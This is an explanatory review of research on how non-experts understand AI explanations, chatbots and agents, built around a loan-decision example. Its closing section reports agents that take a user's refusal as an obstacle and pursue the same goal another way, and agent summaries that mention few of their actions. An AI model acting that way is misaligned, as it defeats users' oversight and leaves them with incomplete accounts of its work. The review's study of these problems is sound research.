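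Maria might also take the largest attribution as advice on what to change. Missed payments had the largest share. If the lender stops counting them after three years, she might wait until one of hers expires, apply again and still be a point short of 25. She could have reached 25 much sooner by paying off 14 of her debt, though debt had a smaller share.

Her brother could make a more expensive mistake. Debt is the only factor with a negative share in his attributions, at −22.5 points. But if he paid off all 100 of his debt to raise his score, it would stay at 70, because the formula already left his debt out.

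*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who learns that cholesterol contributed most to her predicted risk of a heart attack. She may think that lowering it is enough, but the smallest change that would alter the prediction is to lower her blood pressure and exercise more.

### How often people over-interpret

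*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) measured how common such errors are among 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each kind, they judged two statements. The explanation showed one to be true or false but left the other open, so the right answer for the second was "cannot infer from the explanation".

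When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, 85 per cent of answers were right with a chart of how the prediction varied with two inputs, and 68 per cent with a ranking of inputs by overall importance. This fell to 53 per cent with counterfactuals and 50 per cent with the model itself, written out as a formula or a tree. When the explanation left this open, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39 per cent of those answers were right. They did significantly worse with the chart and the ranking, the two explanations they had found easiest. With the ranking and the written-out model, people who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell.

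The study doesn't show that making an explanation clearer makes people misread it. It compared only four kinds of explanation, each with its own questions, and some of the questions may have been harder. Participants may also have avoided "cannot infer" because they expected test questions to have answers. On average they chose it for 1.9 of their 8 statements, though it was correct for 4.

### Nine people who filled in the gaps

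To find out how people arrive at these conclusions, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, for 70 to 90 minutes each. The participants saw three explanations, one at a time, of the score a neural network had given an applicant for a higher credit card limit. The explanations were a set of attributions, a counterfactual, and a set of curves. Each curve showed how this applicant's score would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same. Maria's curve for debt would be a line falling by half a point per thousand, and her brother's would be flat.

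For each explanation, the interviewers asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what would bring the score up to 50. None of the explanations could answer all four questions. People generally read correctly what was in front of them, but when the answer wasn't there, they rarely noticed. Instead, they assumed a rule about how the explanation worked and used it to get an answer:

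| Explanation | What people wanted to know | What they assumed | People, out of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributions | Would raising this input raise the score? | The size and sign of its share show this | 4 |
| Attributions | What should the applicant change? | The signs of the shares show which way to change the inputs | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which inputs mattered most? | The ones in the smallest set of changes | 7 |
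| Counterfactual | Did this input help or hurt? | The direction of the suggested change shows this | 4 |
| Curves | Which inputs mattered most? | The ones whose curves are steepest or most striking | 9 |
| Curves | Did this input help or hurt? | The applicant's position on the curve shows this | 6 |
| Curves | What about other applicants? | Their curves follow the same trends | 9 |

One participant reasoned that because three inputs had contributed negatively, "their values were low and we need to increase them". By that reasoning, Maria should borrow more, since her debt had a negative share. She would probably see the mistake by common sense, but common sense helps less with an unfamiliar input.

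The interviewers also had people explain how they reached each answer. Explaining may make people more modest about how well they understand zippers, but here it evidently didn't make them doubt their assumptions, which sounded reasonable.

Next, the participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. They often relied on the explanation they found most intuitive, treated the others as confirmation when they seemed to agree with it, and ignored them when they didn't. One participant who couldn't understand the attributions kept using the curves to judge importance.

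An ordinary chat explainer, which answered each question with a suitable explanation, didn't reliably correct the misreadings either. One participant read the attributions and still thought the inputs in the counterfactual must be the important ones. The chat had provided the right information but had never pointed out what was wrong with the participant's original inference.

Nine interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The questions also assumed that people had an answer, for example by asking which three inputs had the biggest impact, so some people may have invented a rule to be helpful.

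### A guide that states what an explanation cannot show

The researchers then built the Explanation Navigator, a chat system that works out what the user wants to know and compares this with written notes on what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the system tells the user why and then presents one that can. The design draws on research showing that people give up a misconception more readily if they learn why it is wrong as well as what is right.

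They tested it on 316 people, who saw either attributions or curves. One group got the explanation with a brief note on what it showed. Another could also use a chat that stated the explanation's limits but offered no alternative, and a third used the full Navigator. Both chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chat. The explanation contained the answers to four of them. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", and people chose it this often:

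| Explanation | Brief note only | Chat that states limits | Full Navigator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The Navigator's gains over the brief note were large, at 37 points for attributions and 44 for curves. They do not seem to come only from people saying "cannot tell" more often, because that should have lowered accuracy on the questions people could answer, and accuracy on those questions rose. With attributions, it went from 67.6 per cent with the note to 79.2 per cent with the chat that stated limits and 80.4 per cent with the Navigator.

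Some of the gain may come from time and practice, since the chat groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the other group 10. The two chats took nearly the same time, so comparing them is fairer. That comparison suggests that people learn the limits of an explanation better when they also see one that answers their question.

The test came straight after the practice, though, and covered kinds of misreading that the researchers had already found in the interviews and written into the system's notes. No group used the ordinary chat explainer, so the evidence that it fails comes only from the nine interviews. People who had used the Navigator still failed to recognise more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

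Satisfaction ratings would not have shown most of the improvement. The groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations. Among people shown attributions, those whose chat only stated the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than those who had just the note, even though they were better at recognising what it couldn't show. A lender that chose its letters by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the sentences that prevent misreadings.

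A letter can't list every limit, and a full list would overwhelm readers, according to the 2025 paper on complementary explanations. Maria's letter could at least include a warning that debt may count differently for other applicants and that the factor with the largest number isn't necessarily the one to change. It is unclear whether two sentences would be enough, because the note in the trial described only what the explanation showed.

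## Methods that make systems comprehensible to non-experts

Maria's lender could make its decisions easier to understand by changing its model, changing the explanations it sends, or teaching applicants about such models beforehand. Researchers have tried all three approaches on people without technical training. Most trials were short and online, and few methods have reliably helped people.

### A model that people can read

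The most direct method is to replace a complicated model with a simple one, so that people can predict what it will do and notice when it is wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing how a simple model worked helped people predict its output but did not help them notice its mistakes.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a readable model that predicts how many bikes a city's residents will rent in a given hour. The model calculates a contribution for each input, such as temperature or time of day, and a chart shows how it varies with the input. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as expecting more rentals in high winds. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and received feedback on their own predictions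 and the model's.

They then answered 48 per cent of questions about the model's behaviour correctly, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. For questions about where the model made large errors, they got 33 per cent right, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. People had therefore learned something about the model, but they still got about half the questions about its behaviour wrong, even though the model was designed to be readable and the experiment took 74 minutes on average.

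In one trial, people given a readable model predicted bike rentals more accurately than the model did. Their predictions were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. Kruschel and colleagues caution that people may have relied on what they already knew about cycling. The trial also had no group with an unreadable model, so it can't show how much the readable one helped.

### Fewer new terms and more familiar ones

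Even a simple model needs a description, and some descriptions take much more effort to read than others. Lage and colleagues measured this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). In two settings, they had people answer questions using written rules. They varied the length of the rules, how often the rules repeated an input, and how many new concepts, or names for combinations of conditions, the rules introduced. The lender could introduce a new concept by writing: "A strained applicant owes at least half of what she earns and has missed at least two payments. We refuse strained applicants with an income below 49." The rule is correct and covers Maria, but to use it she has to remember what "strained" means.

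| Added complexity | Effect on the time people needed |
| --- | --- |
| New concepts | Up to about 20 seconds more, significant in both settings |
| More lines | Up to about 10 seconds more, significant in only one setting |
| Repeated inputs | No significant effect |

People also took longer when the rules defined a concept separately than when they stated its conditions in the line that used it. This suggests that the lender should drop the word "strained" and write: "We refuse applicants with an income below 49 who owe at least half of it and have missed at least two payments." If the lender needs these conditions again later, repeating them will probably slow readers less than making them learn a name.

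But people who read slowly don't necessarily understand less. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the research, found that accuracy tended to fall as explanations got longer but may have risen slightly as they introduced more concepts. The researchers wondered whether new concepts make people concentrate. If so, the benefit might not extend to Maria, who isn't being paid to finish reading and can stop when a letter becomes tiresome.

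Familiar names for the inputs should also help people recognise what an explanation refers to. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) describe how, while preparing a trial, they asked 80 computer science students to predict the output of a model trained on diabetes data. Some students had to look up the medical terms online, and others guessed. The students also struggled to remember numerical thresholds, which varied from case to case.

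For the main trial, the researchers switched to a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Most of its inputs, such as occupation, were categories rather than numbers. They also changed several other things, so the trial doesn't show how much the familiar names helped. Still, if computer science students have to look up a model's inputs, a lender shouldn't expect applicants to know what "revolving utilisation" means.

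### Counterfactuals with single values or ranges

Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people act to change an outcome. Most programs that generate them give single values, as in "You would have got the loan with a debt of 6." Taken literally, this leaves an applicant unsure whether a debt of 5 would also be enough. She can infer that it would from common sense, but common sense would help her less if the input were her number of bank accounts.

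An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as "a debt of 6 or less", and can combine several inputs. For example, Maria would get the loan with any income from 44 to 48 and any debt from 10 to 14, because even the least favourable combination scores 44 − 7 − 12 = 25.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two kinds in a trial with 236 people, who estimated house prices with the help of an AI. Each person got either no explanation, scores for the importance of each input, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The trial had three rounds:

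1. In 20 cases, people saw a description of a house, the AI's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. In 20 more cases, they saw only the description, and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction.
3. In 30 cases, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. Better estimates gave them a better chance of winning a gift card.

Only the people given interval counterfactuals did significantly better than the group without explanations. Their estimates in the first round were closer to the true prices, which Röber and colleagues interpret as better understanding. In the third round they chose the AI more often, which the researchers call demonstrated trust.

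None of the explanations helped people predict the AI in the second round, which is the closest to a forward simulation test. Interval counterfactuals may therefore have helped people use a prediction they could see, without teaching them how the AI works. The increase in trust also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten inputs.

The trial also did not show that ranges are better than single values. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, and single values came fairly close to a significant benefit of their own in the first round (p = 0.08). People may also have found little use in either kind of counterfactual, because both explained what would lower the predicted price by 50,000, which they hadn't asked about. If the lender has to choose, "6 or less" is still the better wording, since it is just as short and gives Maria more information.

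Counterfactuals did less well in a study of loan decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on loan applications, most with advice from an AI and some with one of four kinds of explanation. The counterfactual explanation was three altered versions of the application, with the changes highlighted. People who saw it found their explanation harder to understand than did people who saw feature attributions. They also found the AI's other information, such as its confidence, harder to understand than did people who got this information without any explanation.

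Cau and Spano asked people to rate how easy the material was but didn't test what they had understood, and the two can differ. In Xuan and colleagues' earlier trial of four kinds of explanation, people were best at recognising what they couldn't infer when they had counterfactuals. Some of the difficulty may also come from the format, since comparing three versions of an application with eleven entries takes more work than reading one sentence.

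Even people who liked the counterfactuals may have misread them. One of Cau and Spano's participants said that going through the scenarios showed which attributes were more important. Most of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed drew the same unsupported conclusion.

### Changing the inputs and watching the output

Most explanations are still static, according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*. An interactive explanation lets people change the inputs and see how the output changes, so that they learn to predict what the system will do.

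In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues report an early trial of this with non-experts. They had 199 people use different interfaces to learn about an algorithm for university admissions. Some interfaces showed how the algorithm worked inside, while others showed only its inputs and outputs. Some were static, while others let people change an applicant's details and see the new decision. The researchers then asked people how particular changes would affect the decision and had them predict what the algorithm would do.

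People's understanding improved, but Mindlin and colleagues point out that the researchers didn't measure how well people could guess the decisions beforehand, so it isn't certain that the explanations caused the improvement. Most people would expect better grades to help an applicant, for example, without seeing an explanation.

Interactive controls can reveal what a letter about one case can't. Suppose the lender's website lets Maria try out different applicants and see their scores. She enters her brother's debt of 100 with an income of 60 and no missed payments, and gets a score of 10. When she raises the income to 61, the score jumps to 61, so she can tell that the model has stopped counting the debt. But people may not think of such comparisons themselves. Participants in Chromik and colleagues' study could also try out made-up borrowers and still did badly on the test. The lender could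 therefore suggest a few revealing comparisons.

### Asking questions in conversation

In a conversation, people can ask for just the information they want. If a language model simply makes up the answers, they may be false, so developers of conversational explainers often use the language model only to work out what the user is asking. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe a system of this kind. If Maria asked it, "Would I have got the loan with one missed payment?", it would work roughly as follows:

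1. A language model translates her question into a command, such as "take Maria's application, set missed payments to 1, predict the result". The software prevents it from writing anything that isn't a valid command.
2. A separate program runs the command on the lender's model, which gives the changed application a score of 40 − 10 − 6 = 24.
3. The software inserts the result into a ready-made sentence that tells Maria she would still have been refused.

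If Maria then asks "What about none?", the system can use her earlier question to interpret this one. If she asks which input mattered most, it runs LIME and SHAP on her case and uses the explanation that does best on a variant of the removal test, which slightly changes the top-ranked inputs instead of removing them.

The answer therefore comes from the lender's model or an explanation method, not from the language model. But the language model can still mistranslate a question, and then Maria would get a correct answer to a question she hadn't asked. On three sets of test questions, the best translator produced exactly the right command 64 to 77 per cent of the time. The ready-made sentences repeat conditions such as "age greater than 30", so an attentive user may notice the mistake.

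Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 health workers, nearly all of whom had no training in machine learning. Each answered five questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard, where they had to find the right charts themselves. Of the questions they answered, they got 91.8 per cent right with TalkToModel and 66.1 per cent with the dashboard. They also gave up less often with TalkToModel, so they answered about 79 per cent of all the questions correctly with it and 49 per cent with the dashboard.

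This shows that people found information faster and more reliably by asking for it. It doesn't show that they understood the diabetes model better, because they had the tool in front of them throughout. Many of their mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions that required going through several menus. A loan officer who always has such a tool might be satisfied with this, but she would also need to know what to ask.

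Mindlin and colleagues compared two ways of explaining an income model. Participants first predicted the model's output using only their intuition. One group then read a report containing all the explanations, while the other chose questions from a list and read the answers one at a time in a chat window. Finally, both groups predicted the model's output again without access to the explanations. Among the 107 people in the analysis, the chat group did significantly better on this final test (p = 0.004), though the groups had started out about equal. The chat group didn't rate their own understanding any higher, so an experiment based on ratings would have missed the benefit.

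The people who improved most asked more questions, particularly about what would happen if a single input changed. They typically began by asking which inputs were most important. That may be a good order for learning about a model, but attentive people may simply ask more questions and do better on tests. The comparison included only 15 people who improved a lot and 15 who didn't.

Kruschel and colleagues found no such benefit. About half of their 42 participants could ask a language model about the bike-rental charts, and the rest had a written list of questions and answers. After losing access to this help, the groups correctly answered 50 and 47 per cent of the questions about the model, respectively. The difference wasn't significant, but with so few participants the trial could easily have missed an advantage of ten percentage points. Participants also made only modest use of the help.

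The two trials may conflict less than they seem to. In Mindlin and colleagues' trial, nobody in the chat group typed a question, so the group may have benefited just from getting one answer at a time, while the other group received a full report. A well-organised list of questions and answers, like the one Kruschel and colleagues provided, can have the same advantage. If this is right, a page of common questions and answers could give a lender much of the benefit of a chat.

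A more fluent conversation may even do harm. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications with an AI's advice. Some got no explanations. The others got them through a dashboard, one of two chats with ready-made options, or a chat in which GPT-4 chose the explanation methods and put their results into its own words. People's ratings of their understanding didn't differ significantly between the dashboard and the chats with ready-made options. On the one measure that didn't rely on ratings, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the others who got explanations.

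That measure compared the inputs people said had most influenced their own decisions with the inputs that most influenced the AI, according to SHAP. Someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would also have scored badly, so the result is only weak evidence that GPT-4 made people understand the AI less.

Some conversational explainers let the language model answer on its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, trained a model to discuss heatmaps and similar explanations of image classifiers. To reduce false answers, they filtered its training conversations with a detector that told true statements from false ones 79.5 per cent of the time. They tested the model with 60 university students and staff who had no background in explainable AI. Participants looked at explanations of three classifiers that had given the same answers for the same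 five pictures, and picked the classifier they thought would do best on new pictures. People who had talked to the trained model improved more at this than people who had talked to a model without this training or had reread the material.

The researchers had chosen pictures for which the more accurate classifiers also had more sensible-looking explanations. So the trial shows that a conversation can teach people to read a heatmap, but it doesn't show whether they can tell when a sensible-looking heatmap is misleading. Each combination of group and explanation method also had only five people.

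*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) reports a trial in which people used both an assistant and a dashboard to learn about a model of heart disease. They found the assistant easier to start with, and its answers were more clearly about one patient. The dashboard let them see the explanation for a patient alongside the model's general behaviour. It also made clear which information came from the model, which is harder to tell in a conversation because the assistant describes the model in its own words. For Maria, a chat might be the best way to start, but it should include a link to the formula.

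### Teaching people about AI first

People could also learn about AI before they use a particular system, for instance in school or from a short tutorial. This is meant to help them assess the system's output. People seem to want such background, since Zhang and colleagues' participants used the chat to ask about AI in general as well as about the explanation they had seen.

He et al. cite a 2022 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, in which a tutorial on an AI system's limitations made people less likely to rely on it too much. But people can become more cautious without understanding a system better. A person who learns only that AI makes mistakes may distrust good and bad advice equally. And because the tutorial was about the system people were about to use, the result doesn't show that a general course on AI would help.

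General teaching can't replace an explanation of the particular system. If Maria had learned at school that models are trained on past records and can treat groups differently, she still wouldn't know about the exception for high earners. But she might think to ask whether debt counts equally for everyone. The trial of the Explanation Navigator suggests that lessons about the limits of explanations may be useful in the same way.

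### Who took part, and for how long

These trials don't show how well any of the methods would work for the public. Many participants came from websites where people take part in studies for money, and they may be more used to following instructions and answering test questions than the average applicant. Nearly all participants in Röber and colleagues' trial had a university degree. Kruschel and colleagues recruited people whose jobs involved making decisions, and Zhang and colleagues recruited at a university.

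Researchers also usually leave careless participants out of the results. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107, after removing those who hadn't finished, had rushed or had failed attention checks. One check involved an irrelevant input, "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always presented as the least important. The researchers excluded people who still used it to justify their final answers. These exclusions make it easier to compare the two kinds of explanation among people who pay attention, but a lender also has to write to applicants who skim.

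There is little evidence on older people. The participants in Cau and Spano's study were between 18 and 74, but their average age was 32, and in Röber and colleagues' trial it was 34. None of these trials included children, who also use AI systems. The researchers also don't seem to have looked separately at people who struggle with numbers, though most of the explanations consisted of numbers, charts or tables. These people may need a different kind of explanation rather than just a shorter one.

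The trials were also brief. Cau and Spano's took 18 minutes on average, and half of Mindlin and colleagues' participants finished within 26 minutes. The tests came in the same session as the explanations, so they don't show what people remember a week later. This matters less for Maria, who can reread her letter, than for a loan officer who learns about the model in a training course and has to recognise its mistakes months later. Researchers would have to test the loan officer again at that point, on new cases and without the course materials, to find out what she remembers.

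## Understanding chatbots and AI agents

Nearly all of these trials used systems that do one job, such as pricing houses or judging loan applications. Maria probably spends more time with a general-purpose assistant, and knowing the loan model won't help her much with it. The loan model has three inputs and two outcomes, so a person can eventually finish studying it. An assistant accepts any text, may answer the same question differently tomorrow, and runs on a model that its developer may replace before she has got used to it.

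A language model's abilities are uneven in ways people don't expect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because users can't tell in advance where it is unreliable. When we don't know whether a person can do something, we infer it from what else they can do. For example, someone who can define a metaphor can usually spot one in a poem. But according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), language models frequently do well on one test of a concept and badly on another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy.

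### Mental models and folk theories

According to Mueller and colleagues, a good mental model, or inner picture of a system, helps a user predict what the system will do and understand its limits. Folk theories are the simplified accounts of a technology that ordinary users rely on when they can't see how it works. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers often use "mental model" and "folk theory" interchangeably, which makes it unclear what a study has measured.

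Mistaken beliefs about an AI system can cause harm. For example, a programmer may believe that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, which only specifies the files that version-control software should skip. If the programmer is wrong, the agent may send confidential data to another company.

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers have to get people to express it. Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods into four groups, each with its own weakness:

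| Method | What people do | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews and open questions | Describe the system in their own words | They may invent a theory because someone asked for one |
| Thinking aloud and teaching back | Talk while using the system, or explain it to someone else | Habits they can't put into words stay hidden |
| Comprehension scales and prediction tests | Rate statements or predict outputs | The questions cover only what the researchers thought of |
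| Drawing and card sorting | Sketch the system or group its functions | The researchers have to interpret the result |

The methods can give different results for the same person. Maria might tell an interviewer that her assistant "looks things up", but correctly predict in a test that it will invent a reference. Her prediction would then be more accurate than her explanation of how the assistant works.

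### Guessing from one answer to the next

People can't try an assistant on everything, so they ask a few questions and guess the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, argue that these guesses partly determine how well a model performs in practice, because people choose what to use it for:

performance in use = the sum, over all questions, of (the share of uses that go to that question) × (1 if the model answers it correctly, 0 if not)

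A more capable model can therefore give more wrong answers if its user misjudges what it can do. Suppose two models can do all arithmetic, and one of them can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees that the weaker model can only do arithmetic gives it only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. If she concludes that the stronger model can do all mathematics and gives it equal amounts of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, a third of its answers are wrong.

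Vafa and colleagues measured how people guess by asking them to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. They didn't revise it for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to change people's minds. The researchers collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict the revisions. BERT predicted that people would revise more often after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one.

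The researchers then compared the beliefs BERT predicted people would hold with the actual answers of eight models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, at 0.569, when misplaced trust and misplaced doubt counted equally. It came last, at 0.379, when misplaced trust counted so heavily that a person should use a model only if she is 99 per cent sure it will answer correctly. This is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more, because the best model in that comparison scored only 0.392 and the beliefs were BERT's estimates. It is safer to conclude that greater ability brought no improvement when misplaced trust counted this heavily.

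These results are dated. One of the models worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic, a mistake that current models rarely make. No one seems to have repeated the measurement with a current model, but the reason people guess wrong may still apply.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people assume problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. Of 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent and people solved an average of 67 per cent. ChatGPT did no worse on the problems people struggled with than on the rest, but participants expected it to. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of another person's chance of solving it by 6.5 percentage points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2.

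In a further experiment, participants repeatedly assigned problems to a human or an AI and saw whether the solver succeeded. Humans solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. On an equal mix, giving the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI would yield 72 per cent correct, compared with 66 per cent for the AI alone. Yet after 60 rounds many participants gave every problem to the AI, as if being better at hard problems meant being better at easy ones too.

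The same assumption can make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers from a chatbot that gives advice on raising children and is usually very helpful. Some answers misunderstood the question in a way a person might, such as telling a parent who asked which car seat to buy where to install it. Others were equally useless but much stranger, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. Later, 49 per cent of the parents who saw the understandable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the strange ones.

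People's experience with an AI on one task also affects what they expect of it on another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to correct grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Each additional 10 points of accuracy that people attributed to the AI by the end of one task raised their starting estimate for the next by 3 to 4 points. The researchers had set the accuracy separately for each task, though some carryover is sensible when the same system does both. People then corrected their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate probability theory recommends. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence against it.

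### What models know and what people think they know

Maria would need to guess less if each answer came with a reliable sign of how likely it was to be right. Models contain some of this information, but users normally see only the text. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option, and these probabilities are higher, on average, for correct answers.

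In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how well people's estimates and models' own probabilities separate correct answers from wrong ones. People read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the chance that it was right. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen half the time by chance. This happened 75 to 78 per cent of the time with the models' probabilities and 59 to 60 per cent of the time with people's estimates.

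In a second experiment, people were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest had about 9 and gave only the model's confidence in its answer. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where such phrases matched the model's probabilities, people judged the answers more accurately.

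Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions the models were unsure of, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. People who relied on a model's general reputation would have looked overconfident as a result. People could also hardly tell the good answers from the bad, probably in part because they lacked expertise in the subjects. The selection of questions doesn't explain that. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are also old.

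An assistant's answer about what it can do is also generated text, and it may be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimated their ability to solve tasks. All of them remained overconfident after repeated failures, though some, especially Claude models, became much less so. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra substantially overestimated its ability to resolve 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, but it was fairly good at ranking the promising ones. Users might do well to ask an assistant which of several tasks it is most likely to complete, and to be skeptical when it says it can complete a particular one.

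### Predicting a system by its beliefs and aims

People usually predict what an assistant will do by assuming that it wants to help, knows a lot and believes what they have told it, rather than by thinking about probabilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behavior from its physical make-up, and the design stance, in which we predict it from how the system is supposed to work. We could predict a chess computer's moves by tracing its circuits or studying its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win and will find a good move.

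The same strategy works fairly well on the loan model. If we suppose that the model wants its money back and believes that missed payments are a bad sign, we will correctly expect it to refuse Maria. But we will probably also expect it to refuse her brother, because his debt of 100 would worry a cautious lender, and that prediction is wrong. Someone who takes the design stance and reads the formula will predict both decisions correctly.

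The intentional stance means predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and aims to it. The best argument for counting this as a kind of understanding is that the alternatives work poorly for chat assistants. Nobody can predict an assistant's replies by tracing billions of weights. The design stance, which predicts a system from what it was designed to do, gives only rough guidance, because most of the assistant's behaviour came from training and no engineer specified it. Ascribing beliefs and aims takes seconds and works in conversations that nobody has had before. If Maria tells the assistant that she is afraid of losing her flat, she can expect advice that takes this into account. Dennett held that a system really has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. One can reject that and still accept that Maria's predictions are often right, which gives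 her some understanding of the assistant if understanding is a matter of having such abilities.

The main argument against Dennett's intentional stance is that it fails where a system is least like a person, which is where people most need to understand it. In the experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants went wrong by assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. This seems to support the argument, but Dennett's strategy doesn't require that assumption. It ascribes the beliefs and aims a system ought to have, given its information and purpose, and such a system could still be worse at long division than at calculus.

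In practice, the two assumptions are hard to separate. Dreyfuss and Raux gave some participants an AI that had a name and seemed to type its answers, and they described its actions in the active voice. They presented the same AI to others as a "black box". Of the participants who saw the human-like version, 34 per cent ended up giving the AI all the problems and 55 per cent made the best choice. With the black box, the figures were 15 per cent and 73 per cent. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

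Descriptions of an AI system also affect other beliefs about it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports this effect on beliefs about the models' mental capacities, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance.

Dennett thought we should drop the intentional stance when a system malfunctions, and experienced users seem to do this. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. People with a background in computer science or a lot of practice treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had chosen to produce it, and found it uncanny. So the stance gives people a real but shallow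 understanding, and they need to know a little about how the system works to recognise when to drop the stance. For example, Maria may take an invented court case for a lie unless she knows that a language model can generate a plausible reference without looking anything up.

### Supervising an agent

An agent takes actions as well as answering questions, so its user has more to keep track of. Suppose the lending agent works through forty applications overnight. The loan officer responsible for it has to know what it plans to do, what it has permission to do, what it did, and what she can still undo. She can correct a wrong score in the morning, but she can't take back an email telling Maria that the lender has refused her application.

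Many systems handle permissions by asking the user to approve each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run.

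The professionals in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) considered what could go wrong with an action and whether they could reverse it. Even they may approve actions out of habit or fatigue, so a long record of approvals doesn't show that they trust the agent. The study also describes a misunderstanding that the intentional stance can lead to. A user who refuses an action often means to forbid its purpose, as a colleague would realise, but the agent may treat the refusal as an obstacle and look for another way to achieve the same purpose. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines an alternative to approving individual actions, in which people without software backgrounds write standing rules in plain language about the consequences they will accept.

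Most people read an agent's own summary of its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with automatic logs from a collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. On average, a summary mentioned about one action in eleven. This figure overstates the problem, because the typical session had 59 actions and the typical summary made four claims, each of which could count for only one action. Readers also don't need to know about every file an agent opened.

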